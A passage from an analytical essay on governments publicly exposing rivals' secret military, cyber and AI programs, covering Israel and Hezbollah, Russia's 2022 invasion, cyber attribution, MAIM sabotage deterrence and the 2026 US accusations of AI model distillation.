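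The project was in the news again by early 2018. That September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the United Nations General Assembly a map of Beirut marking three sites where, he said, Hezbollah was turning ordinary rockets into guided missiles. Hezbollah evacuated the sites within days and had to find new ones. A senior Israeli intelligence official called this a direct achievement of the speech. Netanyahu had also hoped that other governments would press Iran and Hezbollah to abandon the project, but he had little success, and Hezbollah continued it. Israel published more intelligence and enlisted the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, to pressure Lebanon's government.

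When Hezbollah continued the project, Israel did not respond with an open bombing campaign. In August 2019, eleven months after the speech, two drones came down in southern Beirut, reportedly in an Israeli attempt to destroy equipment for the project. Israel did not claim the attack, though a government trying to satisfy angry voters would have had reason to. Israel fought a full-scale war against Hezbollah in 2024, but Hezbollah had been firing across the border since October 2023, so the disclosures of 2017 and 2018 explain the war poorly.

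Israel's behavior in Syria suggests why it held back in Lebanon. Hezbollah had warned that it would retaliate severely for any attack on Lebanese soil, and Israel believed the threat. Syria was fighting a civil war and was much less able to retaliate, so Israel had been bombing military equipment there since early 2013. Israel exposed its enemies' activities in both countries but bombed regularly only where retaliation was likely to be mild. The bombing in Syria began years before the large disclosures of 2018 and 2019, so they cannot have caused it.

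In southern Syria, exposure seems to have replaced some uses of force. Israel killed prominent Iranian and Hezbollah commanders there in 2015, and Hezbollah took revenge. When Hezbollah and Iran later resumed building a network near the Israeli border, Israel was apparently reluctant to kill commanders again and published their names instead. In March 2019 it released "The Golan File", with photographs of the network's leaders, surveillance footage and maps. One aim was to embarrass Russia into keeping its promise to move Iranian and Hezbollah forces 50 to 60 miles from the border.

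One Israeli disclosure did end in a killing. In April 2019 the army published a picture of Bahaa Abu al-Atta, a commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza, and blamed him for rocket fire into Israel. Riemer's *First an Inch, then a Mile* (INSS, 2020) describes the publication as a warning that further rockets could cost him his life. Israel killed him that November. The publicity may have made it harder for Israel to spare him, but he was a likely target anyway because Israel held him responsible for rocket attacks.

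### The German scientists in Egypt

Israel had campaigned publicly against a rival's weapons program once before, with greater damage at home. In the early 1960s, West German scientists were helping Egypt develop missiles. Israel tried to scare them into leaving, and this effort became public in March 1963, according to Israel Hayom's *Declassified 1960s documents point to Israeli-German crisis*. Swiss authorities had arrested two men, one of them Israeli, for threatening the daughter of rocket expert Hans Goercke to make him quit. On 20 March the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a resolution denouncing the scientists' work.

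The head of the security services, Isser Harel, resigned soon afterward. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told his cabinet that he did not accept Harel's "political evaluations" of the affair, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Chief of Israel's Security Services Resigns; Germany Is the Issue*. Press reports claimed that Ben-Gurion was unhappy about a "dangerous" turn in Israeli policy, from opposing Egypt to opposing West Germany. Israel was receiving money and weapons from West Germany, so it had good reason to avoid a quarrel.

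Ben-Gurion's office denied any split with Foreign Minister Golda Meir, who had led the criticism of Germany in parliament, and said he had approved her statement beforehand. He still complained that people had lost sight of the wider balance of arms in the Middle East during the public argument, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Will Continue to Seek Recall of German Scientists from Egypt*. Four opposition parties then forced a special session of parliament. They complained that he had not given them enough information, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Knesset to Discuss German Scientists Issue; No Non-confidence Motion* (1963).

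Riemer and Podeh use this campaign to show how unpredictable coercive disclosure can be. A campaign may backfire, achieve less than the government wanted, or have effects that go beyond its aims or differ from them. They conclude that officials should assess the political consequences beforehand, as well as the danger to their sources.

Accounts of the campaign's results conflict. Harel later called it entirely successful and said the Germans' remaining work for Egypt was "insignificant", according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Campaign to Remove German Nuclear Scientists from Egypt Successful*. But he was defending an operation that had led to his resignation. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reports that at least five experts, apparently including Goercke, were returning home, but also that Egypt had approved money to expand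 the work.

Little of the damage to Israel was an audience cost. Harel lost his post over a disagreement about policy toward Germany, and the opposition parties wanted information. The Knesset had directed its demand at the West German government, so its later unanimous resolution complaining that nothing effective had followed was a criticism of Bonn (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Knesset Demands Bonn Stop German Scientists from Work for Egypt*). Making another government responsible for solving the problem reduced the pressure on Israel to act against Egypt, but it led to a dispute with a country whose help Israel needed.

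### Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, 2021–22

In early November 2021, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow to warn President Putin privately that Washington knew what he was preparing. A public campaign followed. In December the *Washington Post* published an American assessment that Russia planned to deploy up to 175,000 troops and invade in early 2022. Over the next two months, American and British officials disclosed what they said were Russian plans to stage a fake attack as a pretext and to install a puppet government in Kyiv.

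On 8 December, President Biden told reporters that the unilateral use of American force against Russia was not "in the cards right now" but that an invasion would bring "severe consequences" (Biden, *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Prior to Departure for Kansas City*). He also promised Ukraine defensive weapons, according to a press pool report from the same day (American Presidency Project, 2021). Three days later, Rappler reported, he said that sending ground troops had "never" been on the table, that Russia's economy would suffer devastating harm, and that NATO's eastern members would need more American and allied forces. He was still threatening sanctions on 25 January (Biden, 2022, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters*).

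Biden went beyond exposure and drew a red line. He named an act and promised a response, but ruled out using American troops as part of it. Russia invaded on 24 February. The United States imposed sanctions, armed Ukraine and reinforced its allies, but stayed out of the fighting.

Riemer argues in INSS's *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022) that publishing the intelligence was a sign that the West was unwilling to fight. A government that intended to defend Ukraine with its own forces would have protected its sources, because it would have needed them in the war. A rival that reasons this way will conclude from exposure that no attack is coming, which is the opposite of what the commitment claim predicts.

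His point about sources is plausible, but exposure is not a reliable sign that a government won't use force. In 1962 President Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba to reinforce an ultimatum. And Biden had already ruled out ground troops by the time most of the disclosures about Ukraine appeared, so Moscow did not need to infer his intentions from them.

Others see the disclosures mainly as preparation for sanctions. Huminski (2023) thinks in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* that the primary goal was to convince allies of the danger and that deterring Russia came second. Dylan and Maguire (2022) suggest in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* that the aim may have changed from deterring an invasion to discrediting Russia's excuses for one. Neither account contradicts Riemer's, because a government that won't fight depends more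 on sanctions, and sanctions on Russia would have been weak without Europe.

Germany's response shows both the disclosures' effect on allies and the limits of that effect. In December and early January, Chancellor Olaf Scholz's new government sought better relations with Moscow and called the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline a private business project. By mid-February, when disclosures were appearing almost daily, Scholz was warning of "serious consequences" and dismissing Russia's claims of genocide as ridiculous. Dylan and Maguire attribute part of the change among NATO allies to legislators and journalists, who could now read intelligence that governments had previously discussed in private. But Scholz would not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline until Russia recognized two breakaway regions of Ukraine, days before the invasion. Russia's actions probably did more to unite Europe than Washington's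 disclosures did.

France and Germany ran no disclosure campaigns. Dylan and Maguire think this was partly because Scholz and President Emmanuel Macron were negotiating with Putin and did not want to narrow their options by exposing him. If so, both governments feared something like the effect that the commitment claim describes. Two simpler reasons were that neither country could collect as much intelligence as the Americans and British, and that French analysts thought Putin was bluffing.

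### Did Biden's promise cap the commitment?

When Russia invaded Ukraine, voters could compare what Biden did with what he had said he would do, and the two largely matched. Carter had given the public no such standard for judging his response to the Soviet brigade in 1979.

The limit also held in March 2022, when President Zelensky asked NATO to close Ukraine's skies to Russian aircraft and Biden refused because American pilots might have had to shoot Russian planes down. Over the next two years the United States sent weapons it had first withheld, including tanks and longer-range missiles, but Ukraine's requests for them arose from the course of the war and would probably have come even if Washington had published nothing beforehand.

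The case cannot show that Biden needed to announce the limit, because public opinion may already have set it. If most Americans opposed fighting Russia anyway, as most had opposed air strikes on Syria in 2013, they would not have punished him for staying out.

Announcing the limit also had a drawback. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, assessed the policy three days before the invasion in The Dispatch's *The Pros and Cons of ‘Deterrence by Disclosure’* (2022). He listed Biden's remarks about not sending Americans to fight among the mistakes that had weakened Washington's position. Following Schelling, he argued that deterrence works partly through the fear that a conflict will get out of control, and publishing intelligence creates little of that fear. Putin could assume he would face sanctions and a better-armed Ukraine but not the American army.

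Refusing to say whether he would send troops probably would not have changed Putin's mind. Huminski believes that little short of Ukraine's surrender would have prevented the war. If so, ambiguity might have gained Biden nothing and left him to explain to voters and allies why he had not sent the troops he had seemed to be considering.

### Did publicity corner Putin?

Some critics blamed the disclosures for the invasion. They argued that once the world had heard Putin was about to attack, he could not send his soldiers home without looking weak. This is the fifth link of the commitment claim, that the target may be unable to yield in public. Dylan and Maguire raise the question without answering it.

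Riemer considers two possibilities. If Putin was bluffing to win concessions and was willing to compromise, Western intelligence agencies strengthened his bargaining position by telling everyone that his threat was real. If he had already decided to invade, the disclosures did not cause that decision, although they may have led him to attack sooner.

The first half of this argument assumes that someone would have offered Putin a concession worth taking. Without one, he would have had to withdraw with nothing to show for the buildup. But he would have been retreating from his own demands, which Russia had published in December 2021 as draft treaties that would have barred further NATO expansion. Those demands committed him more clearly than anything Washington said about his plans.

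Russia's denials also made it easier for Putin to back down. His officials insisted that they had no plan to invade and called the warnings hysterical. On 13 February an unnamed American official predicted that Putin would order the attack on the 16th. The day passed without an attack, and Russia announced that troops were leaving the border. If they had really left, Putin could have cited the withdrawal as proof that the Americans had invented the whole story, as the Soviets had accused them of doing in 1979. Edelman had noticed that Moscow used every lull to mock Washington in this way.

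Publicity could have affected Putin in other ways. Edelman thought that the constant alarms let him pose as a strongman whom the West feared, and Riemer notes that exposure sometimes pushes an adversary to show more determination. Based on public evidence, the claim that the disclosures forced Putin to invade is weak, though evidence from inside the Kremlin might change that assessment.

Riemer thinks Russia canceled or altered the staged attack and the scheme for a new government in Kyiv after Western officials revealed them. Huminski is more cautious, partly because Russia may not have needed a pretext. If the disclosures did have this effect, they worked much as Netanyahu's map had in Beirut. A fake attack is of little use once people expect it, as is a hidden workshop once the enemy knows its address.

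### Accusations after cyberattacks

Cyber operations provide many more cases. Unlike a secret weapons program, a cyber operation has usually done its harm before the government exposes it, and the announcement, called public attribution, mainly tells the public who was responsible. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, reviews American practice in a chapter of *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint study with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. He finds that over ten years American officials publicly blamed foreign state-linked actors for dozens of operations, at a generally rising pace.

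By 2022 the United States rarely made a cyber accusation without taking some further step. This seems to support the second link of the commitment claim, that exposure creates an expectation of a response, though the order of events was sometimes the reverse of what the claim assumes. American law requires the government to name the people it sanctions or prosecutes, so in some cases officials made the accusation because they had already chosen the punishment.

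| Response | What it does | Why its effect is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Embarrasses the accused government | The gains from hacking are usually worth more than the embarrassment |
| Indictment | Charges named hackers and restricts their travel | Rarely leads to an arrest |
| Sanctions | Cut people or organizations off from American banks | The targets often have few ties to those banks |
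| Technical release | Helps possible victims recognize and block the attackers | Leaves the attackers free to change their methods |
| Cyber counterstrike | Disrupts the attackers' own systems | Often secret, so voters may not know that it happened |

None of these responses involves physical force, and most are inexpensive for the accuser. Officials can nearly always find something to announce to show voters that the government has reacted. A cyber accusation is therefore much safer than exposing a missile factory, where the obvious next step is an air strike.

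American leaders who don't react to a serious cyberattack still risk looking weak, and the victims may lobby for action. The 2016 indictment of Iranian hackers was largely a response to demands from big banks whose websites the hackers had attacked. This political pressure can begin before the official accusation, as the blame model by Edwards and colleagues assumes. A senator blamed Iran for the bank attacks before the administration did, and the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit more than a year before prosecutors announced charges.

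One reason Bateman gives for not making an accusation is that it may create demands for stronger retaliation than the government wants or can carry out. He also finds that Americans most often criticize attribution as too weak to deter anyone, and call for much tougher measures to go with it. So some people do expect tougher action after an accusation, but they have not obtained it reliably enough to make officials stop accusing. Bateman quotes the scholar Florian Egloff, who judges that public attribution is "here to stay".

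Repeated accusations may have lowered public expectations, although the evidence is indirect. Many American experts think that some foreign hackers have grown used to exposure and adapted to it. Voters may have grown used to it too. Officials have also encouraged modest expectations. When the United States blamed China for the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, a senior official said twice that "no one action" could change China's behavior. In 2015 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, named China as the leading suspect in the theft of federal personnel records, then remarked that the United States would have done the same if it could, which made it harder to demand retaliation.

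Americans' reluctance to retaliate for the SolarWinds intrusion is consistent with falling expectations. But they might have been just as reluctant if the government had never made such an accusation before, because spying on government networks killed nobody. A survey could separate the two explanations by telling some respondents about several earlier accusations that brought only indictments, then asking all respondents how the government should respond to a new attack.

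The study's Chinese contributors worry more about how the accused government will react. Xu Manshu argues in another chapter of Levite and colleagues that public accusations make compromise harder and revenge more likely. Xu cites North Korean and Russian hacking that followed American accusations and counterstrikes. The sequence alone is weak evidence, because both countries were already hacking American targets. Biden also said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved in one of Xu's examples, the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline.

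Xu's best example of successful diplomacy also fits his argument poorly. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and in September 2015 the two countries' presidents agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets to benefit its companies. Xu credits the envoys who met in the weeks before the summit, while many American analysts credit the indictments and the threat of sanctions. Both may have helped. Either way, the public accusation did not prevent China from making a deal the following year. American officials and security companies saw less Chinese hacking for a while, before it returned to its earlier level.

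### Why these exposures did not bind

In all of these cases, force would have been either very dangerous or out of proportion to the offense. Hezbollah could have fired thousands of rockets at Israeli cities, Russia had nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone wanted to bomb a country for stealing data. The cases therefore provide limited evidence about the carry-over share, s. In the worked example from the bargaining models, raising the cost of force from 14 to 20 would have made the discloser back down even at s = 1. So a government that exposes a rival and doesn't attack may face no audience cost, or it may accept a large one because attacking would be worse.

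The cases refute the strong form of the commitment claim, that exposure regularly drives governments to fight. To show that s is close to zero, researchers would also need evidence that voters did not mind their government's inaction. Israeli polls from the weeks after Netanyahu's speech, for example, might show whether Hezbollah's persistence hurt him.

The disclosers could also respond without using force. Israel could publish another map, and the United States could impose another round of sanctions. Some threatened further exposure instead of force. Riemer and Sobelman describe how a government can release its intelligence a little at a time, increasing the pressure until the target changes its behavior. Their later article, listed under Riemer, applies the idea to Turkey's campaign over the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Turkish intelligence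 shared a transcript of the killing with other agencies, but Turkey had still not published the recording when the article appeared in 2023. A threat to publish is believable because it is easy to carry out, but it stops working once the target decides it can tolerate the embarrassment.

Israel also avoided committing itself to force by asking others to act. It asked Bonn to recall the scientists, Russia to move Hezbollah away from the border, and the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect a warehouse in Tehran. In making these requests, Israel did not tell its voters to expect an attack.

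Governments also choose what to expose, so exposure may have been safe in these cases partly because they judged well when to publish. A government that did the same during a crisis, when its voters were already angry, could fare much worse.

### The price in credibility

Even if a government isn't forced to fight after exposing a rival's activity, it may be worse off if the rival carries on. In *First an Inch, then a Mile*, Riemer warns that continued disclosure can weaken deterrence if the adversary suffers no penalty and no diplomatic or military action follows. The adversary may conclude that the government is afraid to do more and that the exposed activity falls within an "immunity area". He adds that secrecy can be more frightening, because a rival has to fear the worst when it doesn't know how much its enemy has discovered.

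Hezbollah's behavior after 2018 fits this warning but does not confirm it. Israel's restraint in Lebanon had been visible to Hezbollah for years before Netanyahu's speech. Exposure would have done additional harm only if Hezbollah had previously thought that Israel held back because it didn't know about the factories. The greatest risk for any government that exposes a rival's secret program may be that the rival can no longer attribute the government's inaction to ignorance and has to attribute it to choice.

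Exposure can also commit a government to more exposure. Riemer argues that a state known for publishing intelligence may come under pressure to keep publishing, because its silence in the next case could look like ignorance or fear. Britain's defense ministry faced similar pressure at home after it began posting short intelligence updates about Ukraine as a temporary measure. Huminski reports that journalists, ministers and the public asked for so many that the ministry had to add staff. The audience expected a follow-up, as the commitment claim predicts, but it wanted more information rather than military action.

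This pressure can damage the credibility of the intelligence. In 2019, about a week before an election, Netanyahu revealed more suspected Iranian nuclear sites. His office said professional officials had recommended the disclosure, while the opposition accused him of exploiting national security for votes. If voters see disclosures as campaign material, the next one will persuade fewer people, even if it is true and urgent.

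The disclosures about Ukraine also risked a loss of trust if the predicted attack never came. Dylan and Maguire use the term "audience costs" for this loss of trust in an intelligence agency, rather than for the penalty for a broken commitment. Even a warning that prevents an attack can cause the loss, because the prediction then looks wrong. In 1961 Britain sent troops to Kuwait because it expected an Iraqi invasion. No invasion followed, and nobody could prove that the troops had prevented one. France and Germany doubted the 2022 warnings partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

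Edelman also saw a danger in predicting the worst. If Americans and Europeans had expected Putin to conquer Ukraine and he had seized only a small part of it, they might have felt relieved, and their governments might have struggled to win support for sanctions. The full-scale invasion began three days later, so this scenario did not occur.

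## Exposing a covert AI project

Governments have exposed rivals' missiles, troops and hackers, but there is no well-documented case of one exposing a secret attempt to build a dangerous AI system. American officials came closest in 2026, when they accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Predictions about how voters and rivals would react to the discovery of such a project are inferred from older cases and from surveys about fictional crises.

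A government could hide an entire data center or do secret work inside a publicly known one. Secret work in a known data center is harder to expose because a photograph of the building doesn't show what its computers are doing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for stopping such a project is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. The state could also lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason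 to start it.

The threatened responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centers. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as its author's own view, points out that the escalation extends to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks mainly wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors.

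The threat can deter only if rivals know about it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) ask states to clarify their escalation ladders, tie AI sabotage to concrete security interests, hold talks about red lines and agree on ways to verify compliance. They also advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals would see this as an escalation.

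"Superintelligence Strategy," the paper that proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), does not list public exposure among the steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. The communication it describes is between governments, with little role for voters. It predicts that once security experts grasp the danger, states will have little trouble justifying sabotage to their own citizens. On MAIM's escalation ladder, exposure would come after espionage and before sabotage. It might persuade the rival to stop, or it might put pressure on the exposing government to proceed to sabotage.

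### Red lines that voters cannot see

The commitment claim depends on the public being able to tell when a rival has continued its project. MAIM's critics doubt that even intelligence agencies could tell. MIRI argues that a country could move very quickly from an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software, to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Progress toward automated research is also gradual, so a rival could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify a response.

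Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists unclear red lines and limited visibility among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes limited visibility its main objection to such deterrence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is hard to monitor in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND. Nuclear programs need distinctive facilities, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, and inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

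Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They say that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, though some critics fear it could take only days or weeks. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. If all else fails, they write, an early act of sabotage would itself show the rival that it had crossed a line.

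MAIM's advice on ambiguity is reasonable for deterrence between governments, since a rival may hold back because it fears an unclear threat. But ambiguity does not help voters judge whether their own government has kept its word. They can punish a broken promise only if they recognize that the rival has done what it was warned not to do. In the survey on nuclear threats by Smetana and colleagues, failing to carry out an ambiguous threat produced no detectable disapproval. If people react similarly to AI, a discloser that follows MAIM's advice will have a low carry-over share, s. It could back down easily, and the target would know this.

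### What private researchers can see

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a covert AI project's buildings. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing power at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The site was never secret, since land clearing began after an official ceremony in 2023, but the method would also work on an undeclared site if someone knew its location.

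In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to identify the cooling units on and around the data center's buildings. They used the units' type, size and number to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. Traces of moving fans and water vapor above a cooling tower suggested which buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the data center's computing capacity was equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

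An interval that wide would make it hard to enforce a limit on computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that another building will raise the total to 104,000 in December, well within the range the researchers already considered possible. Satellites would show that a new building was in use, but not reliably that the site had passed a limit of, say, 100,000 chips.

The estimate also relies on only seven high-resolution images, the latest from August. Images this infrequent can track construction that takes years, but they could miss recursive self-improvement that takes weeks.

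| Possible red line | How the public would know that the rival had crossed it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adding buildings or cooling equipment at a named site | Commercial satellite images | Ordinary commercial growth looks the same |
| Exceeding a set amount of computing power | Estimates based on cooling equipment and chip sales | The margin of error is very wide |
| Letting AI systems do all the research | A government statement based on spying or inspections | Voters have to trust the government |
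| Refusing inspectors after a set date | The refusal itself | The rival can call the inspection terms unfair |

MIRI favors red lines at an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. These would be easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits. They would also make it easier for voters to see that the rival had ignored the exposure, which is a drawback for the government planning it.

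A rival could respond by placing its project in less conspicuous buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data center facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and notes that published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15. Horinger's estimated 170 megawatts would be less than 1 percent of that mapped capacity. Many Chinese companies rent their space, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, so outsiders may not know who is using a building that they can see in satellite images.

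Private research can also weaken an official accusation. Cottier and Bye found that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger. If Washington denounced a Chinese site the size of Horinger, Beijing could ask why the smaller site was the threat, much as Soviet diplomats asked in 1979 which agreement their brigade had broken. If an outside group revealed a truly hidden site, it could start a public argument before any government had decided what it wanted, and officials would have to confirm the finding, dispute it or refuse to comment.

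### What voters might want done

The second step in the commitment claim is that the public expects a response. Polls show that many Americans dislike AI data centers. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent opposed building them in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54 percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January.

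Neither result shows that Americans want to confront a rival. A person who objects to a data center near their home may have no opinion about one in Inner Mongolia. Even people who fear advanced AI itself might respond to an exposure by asking for negotiations or tighter rules on American companies. An exposure could turn general worry into a demand for action against the rival, as news of the Soviet brigade did among senators, but no survey cited here has tested this for AI.

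Governments would most likely respond with sanctions and chip controls, because these are visible and involve no violence. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to those controls. Tightening existing controls might look like a weak response to a newly announced danger. Covert sabotage could do more harm to the project, but voters would not see it.

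The government could also speed up its own AI work and present this as decisive action. AI companies would welcome the support. MIRI warns that governments may let their companies press ahead because they fear that interfering would make them lose the race. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that such rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. An exposure meant to stop a dangerous project could therefore encourage a second one. Public opposition could be an obstacle, since faster development would require more data centers and Gallup found that most Americans do not want them nearby.

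Military strikes are the response most likely to satisfy people who want the project destroyed, and by far the most dangerous. Fearon argues in the same RAND collection that AI will not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centers would be about as risky as bombing its missile factories.

The worked example from the bargaining models shows what this implies for lock-in. In it, the discloser lost 10 by tolerating the rival's program, 14 by using force, and a further 8 by breaking an explicit threat. Suppose that it would lose 40 by striking an AI project in a nuclear-armed state. It would then back down even after an explicit threat, because it would lose only 18 by backing down. But if the leader also believed that the project would end the country's independence, a loss of 60, the leader would strike without having promised anything.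 Audience costs change the decision only when the loss from force exceeds the loss from tolerating the project by less than 8s, or less than 2 at s = 0.25.

Estimates of what advanced AI could do vary so widely that most leaders would probably fall outside this range. But exposing a project could change these estimates. A president who reveals a project has a reason to describe it as a threat to the nation's survival, since a milder description would make people wonder why the president revealed it. If allies, legislators and the president's advisers believe that description, tolerating the project will seem much worse than before. Karl Mueller warns in the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. An alarming public case for exposure may therefore push a government toward force more than fear of breaking its word does.

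### The accusations of 2026

The accusations against Chinese companies concerned distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. In July 2026, a senior White House official accused the Chinese startup Moonshot AI of secretly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) identifies the official as Michael Kratsios and the Anthropic model as Claude Fable 5.

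In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that named four companies, including DeepSeek. Chan (2026) writes in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the advisory gave more details than earlier accusations and described the activity as "likely with Chinese government awareness".

By then, Kimi K3 was gaining users in the United States, so the July accusation had not driven American customers away. Washington had followed one exposure with a fuller one, a pattern that Riemer observed in Israel. The second came a few weeks before planned talks between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, which were likely to cover AI governance. Officials who feared that an accusation would trap them in a confrontation would probably have chosen another time.

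China's foreign ministry called the accusations smears and attributed the country's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry instead argued that distillation is common around the world, including among American companies. The ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies.

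With that promise, China set a red line of its own, which the United States would cross by imposing penalties. China would then have to retaliate or be seen to back down. The promise is vague enough that a small response would satisfy it, but it still makes it riskier for the United States to act on the accusation. A government that cannot refute an exposure may be able to deter punishment in this way.

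The American agencies named companies and said only that the Chinese government was aware of their activity, so Beijing could have disciplined the companies without admitting fault. Its ministries instead defended Chinese AI as a national achievement and distillation as normal practice.

These accusations are weak evidence of what would happen if a government exposed a covert bid for AI dominance. Distillation is a commercial grievance, and the resulting model was on public sale. A secret project with military uses would frighten people more and matter more to the government running it.

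### How the target might respond

A government accused of running a secret AI project could easily deny it, because a data center used for forbidden research looks like any other. It could also present the project as a source of national pride, as China did with its AI industry in September. The project would then be harder to give up, because the government would have told its own public that it was a triumph.

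The target could try to hide the project better. Mueller lists concealing and hardening AI facilities among the ways to avert an attack, and the target would learn from an exposure which of its precautions had failed. Hendrycks and Khoja think hiding would be difficult because frontier data centers are very large and give off a lot of heat. They also expect hardening to slow the project by diverting money and effort from research.

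Hardening would have a drawback for the discloser even if it slowed the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them. An exposure that prompts the target to hide and fortify its work would undermine both conditions.

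The target might instead accept inspection, especially if the exposing government also opened its own data centers. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got. If she is right, exposure could help when it leads to inspection. Without inspection, exposure would reveal that a project existed but not how close it was to success, which is the uncertainty she fears.

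Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have raised an objection to MAIM that also applies to exposure. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a government loses about as much by halting a project as by having it attacked, because it loses the project either way. In the earlier example of a private warning, the target valued its program at 9. Suppose that sabotage would destroy the program but do no other damage, and that the target thinks sabotage is 80 percent likely. The target's expected loss is then 7.2 if it continues and 9 if it halts, so it continues.

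This target would halt in private if offered something worth more than 1.8, perhaps access to foreign chips. After an exposure, halting would also mean a public humiliation, a loss of 5, so the offer would have to be worth more than 6.8. MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects rather than destroy them. If so, the threat would be weaker still, and the offer would have to be larger.

However, the target might have to stop only its automated research, and could keep its data centers and commercial models. Suppose it would lose 6 by halting on those terms. The private threat would then succeed without any offer. If the same demand were made in public, the target would refuse even if an attack were certain, because it would lose 11 by halting and 9 if the project were destroyed. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a discloser should learn how much the target could keep before deciding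 whether to go public.

### Sabotage after an exposure

A government that exposes a project makes itself the obvious suspect if the project later breaks down. Reporters and rival governments would also be watching the project for signs of trouble, so the target would find it harder to pretend, as President Assad did in 2007, that nothing important had happened.

Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, show how public pressure can have the opposite effect. They study governments that want to use covert action without being blamed by a disapproving audience, such as voters, legislators or allies. Even without a leak, this audience will guess that a government acted in secret if it gets an outcome it wanted and did nothing visible to bring it about. A public measure gives the audience another explanation, even if the measure contributed little.

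In late 1960, while the CIA was organizing Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, President Eisenhower ended Cuban sugar imports and then broke off diplomatic relations. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to reduce the economic damage. Outsiders did not know about this assessment, and one exile leader predicted in January 1961 that Cuba's economic troubles would bring Castro down within three months. If Castro had fallen, many people could have credited the sanctions.

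Joseph and Malis do not discuss AI, but their argument could apply to it. Suppose observers think there is an even chance that the United States will sabotage an exposed project. They expect the project to fail 10 percent of the time if left alone, 40 percent under new chip controls, 60 percent if sabotaged, and 76 percent under both. If the project fails and the United States has taken no public action, they will put the probability of sabotage at 86 percent. If the United States has announced chip controls, they will put it at 66 percent.

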